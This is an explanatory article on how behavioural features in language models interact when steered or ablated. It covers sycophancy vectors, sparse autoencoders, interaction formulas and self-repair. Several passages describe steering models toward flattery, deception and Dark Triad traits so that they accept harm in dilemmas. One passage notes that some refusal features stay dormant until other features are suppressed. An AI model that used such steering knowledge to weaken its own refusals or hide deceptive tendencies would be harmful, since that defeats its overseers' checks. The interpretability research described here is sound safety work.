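# Interactions between behavioural features in language models, and the limits of studying them one at a time

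## What are behavioural features, and how are they studied one at a time?

A behavioural feature is a direction or unit in a language model's internal activity that, when changed, alters how the model acts, such as how often it flatters the user, refuses a request or makes up a fact. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, look for these features hoping to detect unwanted behaviour early and reduce it without retraining the model. In most of their studies, they change one feature and record the effect on one behaviour. But many features are active at once, so the effect of changing one may depend on the others.

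Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user regardless of the facts, is a convenient example because several groups have studied it with the same basic method.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

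Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so a running total travels up the stack, and this running total is the residual stream. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes one step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. At the top, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The scores give probabilities for the next token, and the whole process repeats with that token appended.

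Layers pass information to each other by adding to the residual stream, and a researcher can add to it too. Steering means adding a vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs. A probe reads the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. It is a direction $w$ whose dot product with the residual stream, $w^\top h$, gives a score for whether some concept is present.

### Two ways to find a feature

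The simpler way is subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and ended each one twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the letter of the other answer. They recorded the residual stream at that letter and averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{behaviour}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{opposite})$$

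The question is identical within a pair, so most of what is unrelated to sycophancy cancels out. The result is a steering vector, which also contains anything else that differs consistently between the two sets. If the sycophantic examples happen to be warmer in tone, some of the vector represents warmth. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, describe this risk as contamination by other factors that co-occur in the data.

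A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts with no particular behaviour in mind. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a frozen language model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, an approach that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped to introduce. For an activation $x$,

$$x = b + \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j + \text{error}$$

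Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the error while keeping most of the $z_j$ at zero. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions because researchers suspect that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If the dictionary captures a concept badly, part of that concept may be left in the error, and no feature in the dictionary will reveal that part.

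The two methods also differ in when the researcher chooses the label. With a steering vector, the researcher names the behaviour first and then looks for a direction. An SAE finds the direction first, and the researcher then labels it by reading the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, or by intervening on it and watching the output, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. The label is a hypothesis in both cases, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the dictionary's entries "candidate feature directions".

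### A single-feature study, step by step

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated the subtraction method for character traits, and its procedure is now a common template. The input is a trait name and a short description. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the steps using sycophancy as an example. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). In each pair, one prompt encourages flattery and the other discourages it. The model under study then answers questions under both prompts. At each candidate layer, researchers average the model's residual stream over the tokens of each response and subtract one group's mean from the other's. This gives one vector per layer, and they keep the layer whose vector steers the model most strongly.

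The researchers then intervene by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at every token the model generates, where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less so. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 called this "a great idea" when they added the sycophancy vector and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it.

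Ablation tests a feature by removing it. For a single direction, the researcher subtracts the component of the residual stream along that direction; for an SAE feature, the researcher sets $z_j$ to zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. Steering shows the effect of adding more of a feature, while ablation shows the effect of removing the amount already present, so the two can give different results. For example, a feature that is inactive on a set of prompts can have a large steering effect there but no ablation effect.

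Researchers then score the outputs, usually with another language model that rates each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds two measures: the projection of the activations onto the vector, and the model's decisions, such as how much money it shares in an economic game. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised GPT-4's ratings of sycophancy in open-ended answers. But on multiple-choice questions, it slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

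Repeating the run at several doses gives a dose-response curve, which is usually the main result. The textbook reports that sycophancy progresses from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery as the dose increases. Large doses also make the text less coherent, so careful studies score coherence separately. *Persona Dosing* (2026), for instance, picks the dose that gives the highest trait expression while keeping coherence above a set minimum.

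*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-controlled experiment of this kind. It tested two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, on questions where the user states a philosophical opinion and the model must choose between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The steering strength was chosen on one half of the questions and tested on the other, with some overlap across repeated splits. On Gemma, a vector built to target sycophancy cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points, from a baseline near 60%.

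They also steered with ten random vectors at the same strength, a check that many studies skip. On Qwen, the random vectors reduced sycophancy too, and the sycophancy vector's effect was less than two standard deviations beyond their average. Some of the sycophancy vector's apparent effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. At the highest strengths, some of the steered Qwen runs collapsed into repetitive loops, and this output is no longer sycophantic.

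### What the method has achieved

Studying features one at a time is still useful. Computing a vector with Panickssery and colleagues' method takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor and does not change the model's weights. In Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, how strongly a persona vector was active before the model began its reply predicted how strongly the reply would express the trait. This measurement can already serve as a warning signal without relying on any claim about steering.

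When Anthropic's researchers trained models on data that made them sycophantic, subtracting the vector afterwards made the models less sycophantic but also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test. Adding the vector during training worked better. Because the vector already pushed the model towards sycophancy, training changed the model's weights less in that direction, and its general abilities stayed almost intact once the researchers removed the vector. They also used the vector to identify individual training examples likely to increase sycophancy, including some that a language-model judge had missed.

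*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extends the method to a survey of 53 traits, building a vector for each in two open models and sorting the traits by how they responded to steering. Sycophancy and hallucination were among the traits that steering amplified most. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong without steering and hardly moved. The paper uses these results to question the common picture of a persona vector as a slider that one can move up or down at will.

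### Separation between examples and strength of steering

Researchers would like to predict whether a vector will work before running thousands of steered conversations. A large distance between the two sets of examples in the residual stream might be a sign that it will. Bas and Novak (2025) tested this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* on 50 behaviours, from pirate talk and capital letters to deception and imitations of Marie Curie. They made each vector from 200 examples at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored the steered replies.

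Separation was not a useful predictor of the average trait score (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756). With only 50 behaviours, this result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. As steering strength increased, trait expression rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 across all the steered replies, compared with about 88 for simply asking the model to play the part.

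Other evidence, though, links better separation to better steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai divided the squared distance between the two means by the spread of the examples around them. This ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that steering works better for better-separated behaviours, in 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B.

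The disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. Both positive results come from multiple-choice questions and shifts in answer logits, while Bas and Novak scored free text for how much of the trait was present, rather than how much steering had added. They also describe their separation measure once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it is not entirely clear which quantity failed to predict steering success. A reasonable reading is that separation relative to spread is a helpful screen for multiple-choice tasks, and that raw distance between examples does not guarantee control over what a model writes.

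A more basic reason for caution is that a direction that detects a concept well may not be good for changing it. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa trained a probe that was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best detector discounts directions along which examples vary widely for unrelated reasons. The best steering direction lay closer to the plain difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept that they checked. An accurate probe for sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that the same direction controls it.

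### Two assumptions behind the general claim

Suppose a study finds that a vector raises sycophancy by 20 points. Strictly, the result holds only for that model, those prompts, and whatever else was active while the model processed them. Treating it as a fact about the feature requires two assumptions.

One assumption is that a feature's effect is the same whatever else is active. If $f$ is the behaviour score, $f(h + \alpha v) - f(h)$ should not depend on $h$. Taken literally, this is false for many vectors. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of their samples in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, even though the average effect was positive. We cannot tell from this result which differences between prompts are responsible. The cause could be another feature or a vector that captures the behaviour poorly.

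The other assumption is that the effects of several features add up. The textbook describes work that controls a whole personality with a weighted sum of trait vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. For nine of the ten vectors in that work, the measured trait rose almost linearly with steering strength. But those results don't establish that the effects of two vectors add when they are applied together. When Zeng and colleagues steered 171 pairs of traits at full strength, only 64 pairs kept both traits close to the levels they reached when steered separately.

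If the first assumption always held, the second would too, because adding one feature would have the same effect whether or not the other was present. But the second can hold without the first, since two effects can add up on average even when each varies considerably from prompt to prompt. An interaction is any difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, and measuring it requires runs in which both features change.

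## What does it mean for two features to interact?

The smallest experiment that can reveal an interaction has four conditions. Take two features, A and B, and a behaviour score $Y$, such as the percentage of replies that flatter the user. A researcher runs the same prompts with neither feature steered, with A alone, with B alone and with both, which gives four average scores:

| | B off | B on |
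|---|---|---|
| **A off** | $Y_{00}$ | $Y_{01}$ |
| **A on** | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{11}$ |

If the two effects add up, the joint score should be the baseline plus A's effect plus B's effect, which comes to $Y_{10} + Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. The interaction is the gap between the actual joint score and that prediction:

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula for causes of disease. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.50% for both. If the two effects simply added, the risk for both would be 1.51%, so the interaction is 2.99 percentage points. A positive interaction like this one is called super-additive, and a negative one is called sub-additive.

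Rearranging the formula gives $(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$, which is A's effect with B on minus A's effect with B off. Exchanging A and B gives the same number, so we cannot use it to determine which feature acts on which. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, regret the word "interaction" because it suggests that two causes physically work on each other, when it means only that their effects are not additive.

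### Gating, suppression, reinforcement and redundancy

The invented scores below are percentages of replies that show some behaviour.

| Pattern | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Addition predicts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gating | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Suppression | 10 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 40 | −25 |
| Reinforcement | 10 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 35 | +25 |
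| Redundancy | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 | −30 |

In the gating row, A has no effect when B is off but adds 30 points when B is on. A study that steers A alone would report no effect. A's main effect is 15 points, the average of 0 and 30, which doesn't match its effect in either case.

In the suppression row, B looks irrelevant when a researcher steers it alone, but it cancels most of A's effect. If it cancelled all of it, we could also call this gating by the absence of B. The four scores don't show whether B lowers A's activity or leaves A active and blocks its effect in a later layer. The researcher has to record A's activity while steering B to find out.

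Reinforcement means that each feature has an effect alone, and the two together do more than their separate effects predict. Redundancy means that either feature alone produces the full effect, so adding the other changes nothing. Gating and reinforcement both give positive interactions of similar size here, and suppression and redundancy both give negative ones. Readers therefore can't identify the pattern from a study that publishes only $I$; they need all four scores.

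Redundancy is especially easy to miss with ablation. In the "both" column of the redundancy row, removing either A or B alone leaves the score at 40, while removing both lowers it to 10. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model has to complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary by supplying her name. Three attention heads (units that work in parallel inside an attention block) help write the name. In the intact model, the logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong one. Removing all three heads changed this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable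 from an irrelevant component in any test that examines one unit at a time in the intact model.

This example shows that the sign of an interaction depends on what the researcher measures. Adding two redundant features has less effect than the sum of their separate effects, but removing both does more damage than the sum. Gating does the reverse. If a behaviour needs both A and B, removing either one destroys it and removing the second does no further harm, so the total damage is less than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations of eight sets of three features in a biology model and measures the effects on other features. Of 5,000 effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only 0.14% were larger. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that require several features at once.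 It seems to overlook that such gates would also produce damage smaller than the sum, so these figures cannot rule them out.

All of this treats A and B as if nothing else mattered, when many other features are active too. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, make the dependence explicit. They take the most active SAE features on a prompt, keep some, remove the others and record the model's response. If $g(S)$ is the response when the model keeps only the set $S$ of these features, the interaction between A and B is

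$$I_{AB}(S) = g(S \cup \{A,B\}) - g(S \cup \{A\}) - g(S \cup \{B\}) + g(S)$$

where $S$ now contains neither A nor B. The answer can change with $S$. Two features might reinforce each other in one context and suppress each other in another, and the average over contexts could then be close to zero. An average interaction of zero is therefore weaker than it sounds, just as an average steering effect can hide prompts that move the wrong way.

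### Correlation, angle and cross-effect

Two behaviours are correlated if they tend to rise and fall together across prompts or models. This can be observed without any intervention, and it can happen even when the features' effects are purely additive. For example, emotional prompts might activate a flattery feature and a separate deception feature, making both behaviours more common without either feature changing what the other does.

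*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correlation between two behaviours can reveal little about the mechanism behind it. The researchers measured risk-taking in four open models with questionnaires and two gambling tasks. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers but not the gambling, while vectors built from the model's own gambling choices did roughly the opposite. When the researchers blended one vector of each kind, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire vector in the blend, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases. Someone who saw only the outputs from the first blend might infer a single risk-loving disposition, but two separately steerable directions produced the agreement.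 The blends do not measure whether the directions interact, because the researchers rescaled each blend to a fixed length, which made each direction weaker than it was alone.

The angle between two feature directions does not determine whether the features interact. If the behaviour score were a linear function of the residual stream, $f(h) = c + w^\top h$, adding vectors $a$ and $b$ together would change it by exactly $w^\top a + w^\top b$, the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction would be zero at any angle. Interactions arise because the later layers are not linear, and those layers can combine two perpendicular directions as easily as two similar ones.

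Kocielnik and colleagues tested geometric overlap and shared computation separately, using two families of vectors that changed a model's gambling. One family was built from task instructions and the other from the model's own choices. When the researchers subtracted from each family whatever it shared with the other, about 92% of the steering effect remained. When they instead removed the other family's directions from the model's activations at every layer, the instruction vectors kept only 61% of their effect and the choice vectors only 40%. The two families therefore hardly overlapped where the researchers injected them, but their effects still depended on shared later processing. Some of that processing may have more to do with producing an answer than with risk.

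A cross-effect is a change in one behaviour when a researcher steers the feature for another, as when a flattery vector also makes a model less accurate. It differs from an interaction, which involves two features and one behaviour. Cross-effects can be asymmetric. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two feature vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both results. The similarity measures they tried explained at most 23% of the variation in cross-effects.

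### The scale can decide the answer

Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of replies with both features off, and in 30% when only feature A or only feature B is on. Adding the two increases to the baseline gives a predicted rate of 50% with both on. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, 10% is −2.20 and 30% is −0.85, so each feature adds 1.35. Adding both increases to the baseline then gives 0.50, or about 62%.

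If the actual joint rate is 56%, it is higher than we would predict by adding the two features' effects on probability, but lower than we would predict by adding their effects on log-odds. One researcher could therefore report that the features reinforce each other, and another that they are partly redundant, from the same replies. The gap between the predicted and actual rates is even larger on a ratio scale, where each feature triples the rate and the two together should give 90%.

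Studies of multiple-choice answers often measure logits, while studies of free text usually count the replies that show a behaviour. When a model picks between two answer tokens, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds of one against the other. Two features that each add a constant amount to this difference would not interact in a study that measures logits, but they could clearly interact in one that counts replies.

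Epidemiologists have met this problem with real data. In a different study of smoking and asbestos, which Berrington de González and Cox discuss, smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7 and asbestos alone by 10.2. Adding the two excess risks gives a predicted joint risk of 30.9 times the baseline, and multiplying the two relative risks gives 221.3. The observed figure was 43.1, which is a little above the additive prediction, though not significantly, and far below the multiplicative one. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two causes both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Saying that two features interact, without naming the scale, therefore tells a reader almost nothing except that both have an effect.

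The best scale depends on the purpose. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company whose mentoring scheme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The scheme prevents more resignations on site, but its effect in log-odds is larger for remote staff. Probabilities are likewise the better scale for estimating how many deceptive replies an ablation would prevent. Logits are closer to the model's own computation, so they are better for testing whether later layers combine the features in some special way. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting every scale a reader could reasonably want. The choice matters less when all the rates are near 50%, because probability and log-odds nearly agree there.

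Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The clearest case is a crossover, in which A raises the behaviour when B is off and lowers it when B is on. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example in which one form of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. The gating, suppression and redundancy interactions in the earlier table also remain, because in each of them a feature has exactly no effect in one setting and some effect in the other, and rescaling cannot turn no effect into an effect. The reinforcement interaction in that table may disappear under such a change. However, an experiment can never establish that an effect is exactly zero, and a limited rating scale can easily make a real effect look like zero.

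### Floors and ceilings

If a model's inclination to lie is −1 on a judge's scale whose lowest rating is 1, and features A and B each add 1.5, then the inclination is 0.5 with either feature alone and 2 with both. The effects are perfectly additive. But the judge has to record everything below 1 as 1, so the ratings are 1 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 2 with both, which looks like a textbook case of gating.

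The top of the scale creates the opposite illusion. With a baseline of 3, the same two features each give 4.5 separately and should give 6 together, but the scale stops at 5. The measured interaction is −1, which looks like redundancy. Rohrer and Arslan warn that stronger separate effects make the problem worse because they push more scores to the limit. They suggest statistical models that treat a score at the limit as "this value or beyond", or that treat ratings as ordered categories with unknown distances between them.

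Language models offer another remedy, because when a model answers with a digit from 1 to 5, researchers can read the probability it gives to each digit instead of keeping only the digit it prints. They can then see the chance of answering 2 rise from 1% to 20%, even if the model still usually prints 1. Kocielnik and colleagues calculate their outcomes from such probabilities.

### Three Dark Triad features in Llama 3.3 70B

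Psychologists call Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy the Dark Triad. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) looked for features linked to these traits in Llama 3.3 70B and reported that three of the features act in synergy.

To find the features, Berg and Lulla had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They then picked the three SAE features that best separated the two sets of responses. The features' labels were "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". The main behavioural test had 12 short scenarios about exploitation, callousness, aggression, grandiosity and deception. The model answered each with a digit from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant darker choices. It also faced 20 moral dilemmas, half with a harmful option that brings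 little benefit and half with one that serves a greater good. Berg and Lulla steered each feature alone and then all three together, at the same strength per feature.

| Outcome | Baseline | Manipulation | Disregard | No consequences | Addition predicts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score (1–5) | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| Accepts harm for little benefit | 20% | 30% | 20% | 36% | 46% | 48% |
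| Accepts harm for a greater good | 20% | 36% | 30% | 50% | 76% | 50% |

The three features' combined effect on the behaviour score was 0.77, which is less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32), although the paper states that it "exceeded the sum of individual effects". The note under the paper's table correctly says that the combination had a larger effect than any single feature, but we would expect that if the effects simply added. The shortfall of 0.08 is not good evidence that the features are redundant either. The standard deviation of the scores across trials was 0.05 at baseline and 0.09 for the combination. If the single-feature conditions varied about as much, the standard error of the shortfall is also roughly 0.08.

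The dilemma results do not support the claim either. For harm with little benefit, the joint rate is two points above the prediction, which is one answer out of 50. For harm that serves a greater good, it is 26 points below, because "acting without consequences" alone had the full effect. The shortfall could reflect redundancy between the features or a ceiling on the rate. Berg and Lulla classify half of the scenarios as immune to steering, which would cap the rate at 50%. However, a different set of features in the same study reached 56%, which does not fit that classification. Subtracting the three features also raised both harm rates, to 40% and 36%, so steering in either direction seems to affect the answers.

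Individual scenarios give the synergy claim better support. In one, the model can let a misunderstanding continue for its own benefit. The score was 2.00 at baseline, stayed near that under each feature alone and rose to 3.60 under all three. In another, the model can retaliate for a public insult, and the score rose from 2.00 to 3.40 under all three. Berg and Lulla say that this score also stayed near baseline under single features, but elsewhere they report 2.40 for "acting without consequences" alone. Even so, the joint score is about one point higher than the sum of the single-feature effects would predict.

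If these two scenarios were super-additive, others must have been clearly sub-additive, because the average over all 12 fell slightly short of the sum. Real interactions with opposite signs may therefore cancel out in the average. But the two scenarios were picked from the 12 after the results were in, so they could also stand out by chance. The single-digit answers add to the doubt, because a steady change in the underlying probabilities can abruptly switch the answers from 2s to 4s.

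Berg and Lulla did not run any condition with exactly two features, and this is the most serious gap in the design. Three features have eight possible combinations, of which the study covers five. With three features, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is

$$I_{AB} + I_{AC} + I_{BC} + I_{ABC}$$

where the last term is whatever remains after accounting for all three pairs. The observed total of −0.08 could come from four small terms or from large ones that cancel. For the misunderstanding scenario, two of the features might be enough, and nothing in the data tells us which two.

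They also did not test one feature at a higher strength, which matters because three features push the model harder than one. When they doubled the strength of all three, the combined effect on the behaviour score more than tripled, from 0.22 to 0.77. If a single feature's effect also grows faster than its strength, turning that feature up might produce the same jumps in the two scenarios without the other two. General disturbance is a less likely explanation, because three other features, which Berg and Lulla found by keyword search, left the behaviour score at 1.33 at the same strength. With five features, the score rose to 4.00, but only three of the 12 answers were usable, so adding more features soon stops being informative.

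Each condition had five trials. The paper reports a standardised effect of 10.62 for the combination, which is enormous by the standards of psychology, mainly because five runs of the same questions hardly differ. The score rose by 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a prompt telling the model to be Machiavellian raised it to 4.83. More repetitions of the same 12 questions would not show whether the result holds for other scenarios. Interactions also need more data than single effects because the formula combines four noisy averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction half the size of a single effect therefore takes about eight times as many runs per condition.

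The paper's title comes from its finding on deception. In one scenario, the model could let a colleague take the blame, and in another, it could hide a car's defect from a buyer. Both scenarios scored 1.00 at baseline, under each feature alone and under all three together. Berg and Lulla infer that exploitation and deception may use different pathways. But 1 is the lowest possible score, so a model could become somewhat more willing to deceive and still output 1 every time. The interaction formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which looks like perfect addition but provides almost no information about whether the features interact.

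The floor is only part of the explanation. A scenario about ignoring bullying also started at 1.00, but "acting without consequences" alone raised its score to 2.00. The deception scores could rise too, since an average of 4.83 under the Machiavellian prompt is possible only if each of them reached at least 3. So these three features probably do affect deception less than some other behaviours, at this strength and in these two scenarios.

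In a separate game, the model could mislead another player about which option pays more. Its answers were identical in every condition, including under the Machiavellian prompt, and it kept recommending the same option when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs. It was apparently following a default preference, so the game cannot show whether steering made it more willing to lie.

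## Why do features that add up inside the model not add up in behaviour?

An SAE represents an activation as a sum of feature vectors, so the features add up by construction. If features A and B are both active on a prompt, removing both subtracts exactly A's vector and B's vector. But the sum only describes the residual stream at one layer. Behaviour depends on what the later layers compute from it, and A's effect on those layers can change when B is present.

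### When effects would add exactly

As the previous section noted, the effects of two added vectors sum exactly if the rest of the network is affine, meaning that the behaviour score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The same holds for any set $S$ of SAE features that a researcher keeps. If $\delta_i = z_i d_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ and $h_0$ is the rest of the activation, which stays fixed, then

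$$\begin{aligned} g(S) &= c + w^\top \Big(h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\Big) \\ &= (c + w^\top h_0) + \sum_{i \in S} w^\top \delta_i \end{aligned}$$

With a linear readout of the activation, each feature contributes $w^\top \delta_i$ whatever else is in $S$, so every interaction is zero. Ma and colleagues used this to check their method. When they replaced the model's behaviour with a linear readout, their measure of non-additivity was zero, apart from rounding error.

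Real networks are not affine, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show what determines the size of the departure. They study patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's output with the output it has on a different prompt. The same algebra applies when a researcher adds two vectors $a$ and $b$ to an activation:

$$I = a^\top \bar{H}\, b$$

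Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four conditions of the experiment. Second derivatives measure how quickly a slope changes, and they are all zero in an affine network.

The interaction therefore grows with the length of both vectors. If a researcher halves both and the curvature stays about the same, the interaction falls to a quarter, while each separate effect falls only to about half. So weak steering tends to look more additive than strong steering in the same model, and features that add up under weak steering may not add up under strong steering. Ma and colleagues' data fit this. When they removed half of each feature's contribution instead of all of it, the departure from additivity shrank in eight of nine settings.

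### Normalisation, attention and thresholds

Transformers depart from the affine case in a few places, including normalisation. Before each block, and again before the final logits, the model divides the activation by its overall size. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that changing one component's contribution changes this divisor, which rescales all the other contributions.

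For example, take an activation with three numbers, (0, 4, 0), and a score equal to the first number divided by the vector's length. Feature A alone adds 3 to the first number, giving (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and a score of 0.6. Feature B alone adds 12 to the third number, giving (0, 4, 12), and the score stays at 0. With both features, the vector is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13 and a score of 0.23. B has no effect on the score by itself and is perpendicular to both A and the direction that determines the score, yet it removes more than half of A's effect.

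Attention multiplies activations together. Each head computes a query from the token that receives information and a key from every token that could supply it, then multiplies the query by each key to get an attention score. In a one-number example from Edin and colleagues, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, so an input of 3 gives a query of 12, a key of 15 and a score of 180. Suppose feature A supplies 1 of the 3 and feature B supplies the other 2. A alone would give a score of 20, and B alone would give 80. The remaining 80 appears only when both are present, because A's part of the query multiplies B's part of the key and vice versa.

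The head then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Edin and colleagues describe a single attention head that shows the redundancy pattern from the previous section. It gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with the value 1 and no weight to a third token with the value 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes the score of either of the first two tokens, its weight moves to the other and the output is still 1. If the researcher removes both scores, the weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0.

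Edin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They chose cases that already met their definition of redundancy, so the result confirms the mechanism but does not show how often it matters. By their thresholds, such cases occurred in every input they examined, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

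The feed-forward blocks add thresholds. A neuron in these blocks produces little output until its input is high enough. If the threshold is 1 and features A and B each supply 0.6, neither activates the neuron alone, but together they exceed the threshold by 0.2, which is a simple case of gating. Many current models also multiply two signals inside each neuron. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give the formula for four open models from different families. In three of them it is

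$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\, u$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the normalised activation, and SiLU is a smooth version of a threshold. (Gemma uses a similar function in its place.) A feature that raises only $g$ has no effect on the neuron when $u$ is zero, however strong that feature is.

### Redundancy and self-repair

The backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied in GPT-2 are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two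 changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that had been proposed as an explanation for self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. Self-repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, removing a useful head improved the prediction. Safety behaviours can also have redundancy. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report that some features involved in refusal stay dormant until other features are suppressed.

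Self-repair does not always mean that features interact, though. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, as if something had compensated for most of the loss. If two features at the same layer both pass through this later component, each loses 70% of its effect, and the remaining effects still add up exactly.

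The early and late components interact. Removing the late component raises the logit by $0.7x$ if the early one is present, but has no effect if the early one has already been removed. The affine proof doesn't cover this case because it requires each removal to subtract a fixed vector, and the late component's output depends on the early one. So ablations at different layers can interact even in a linear network.

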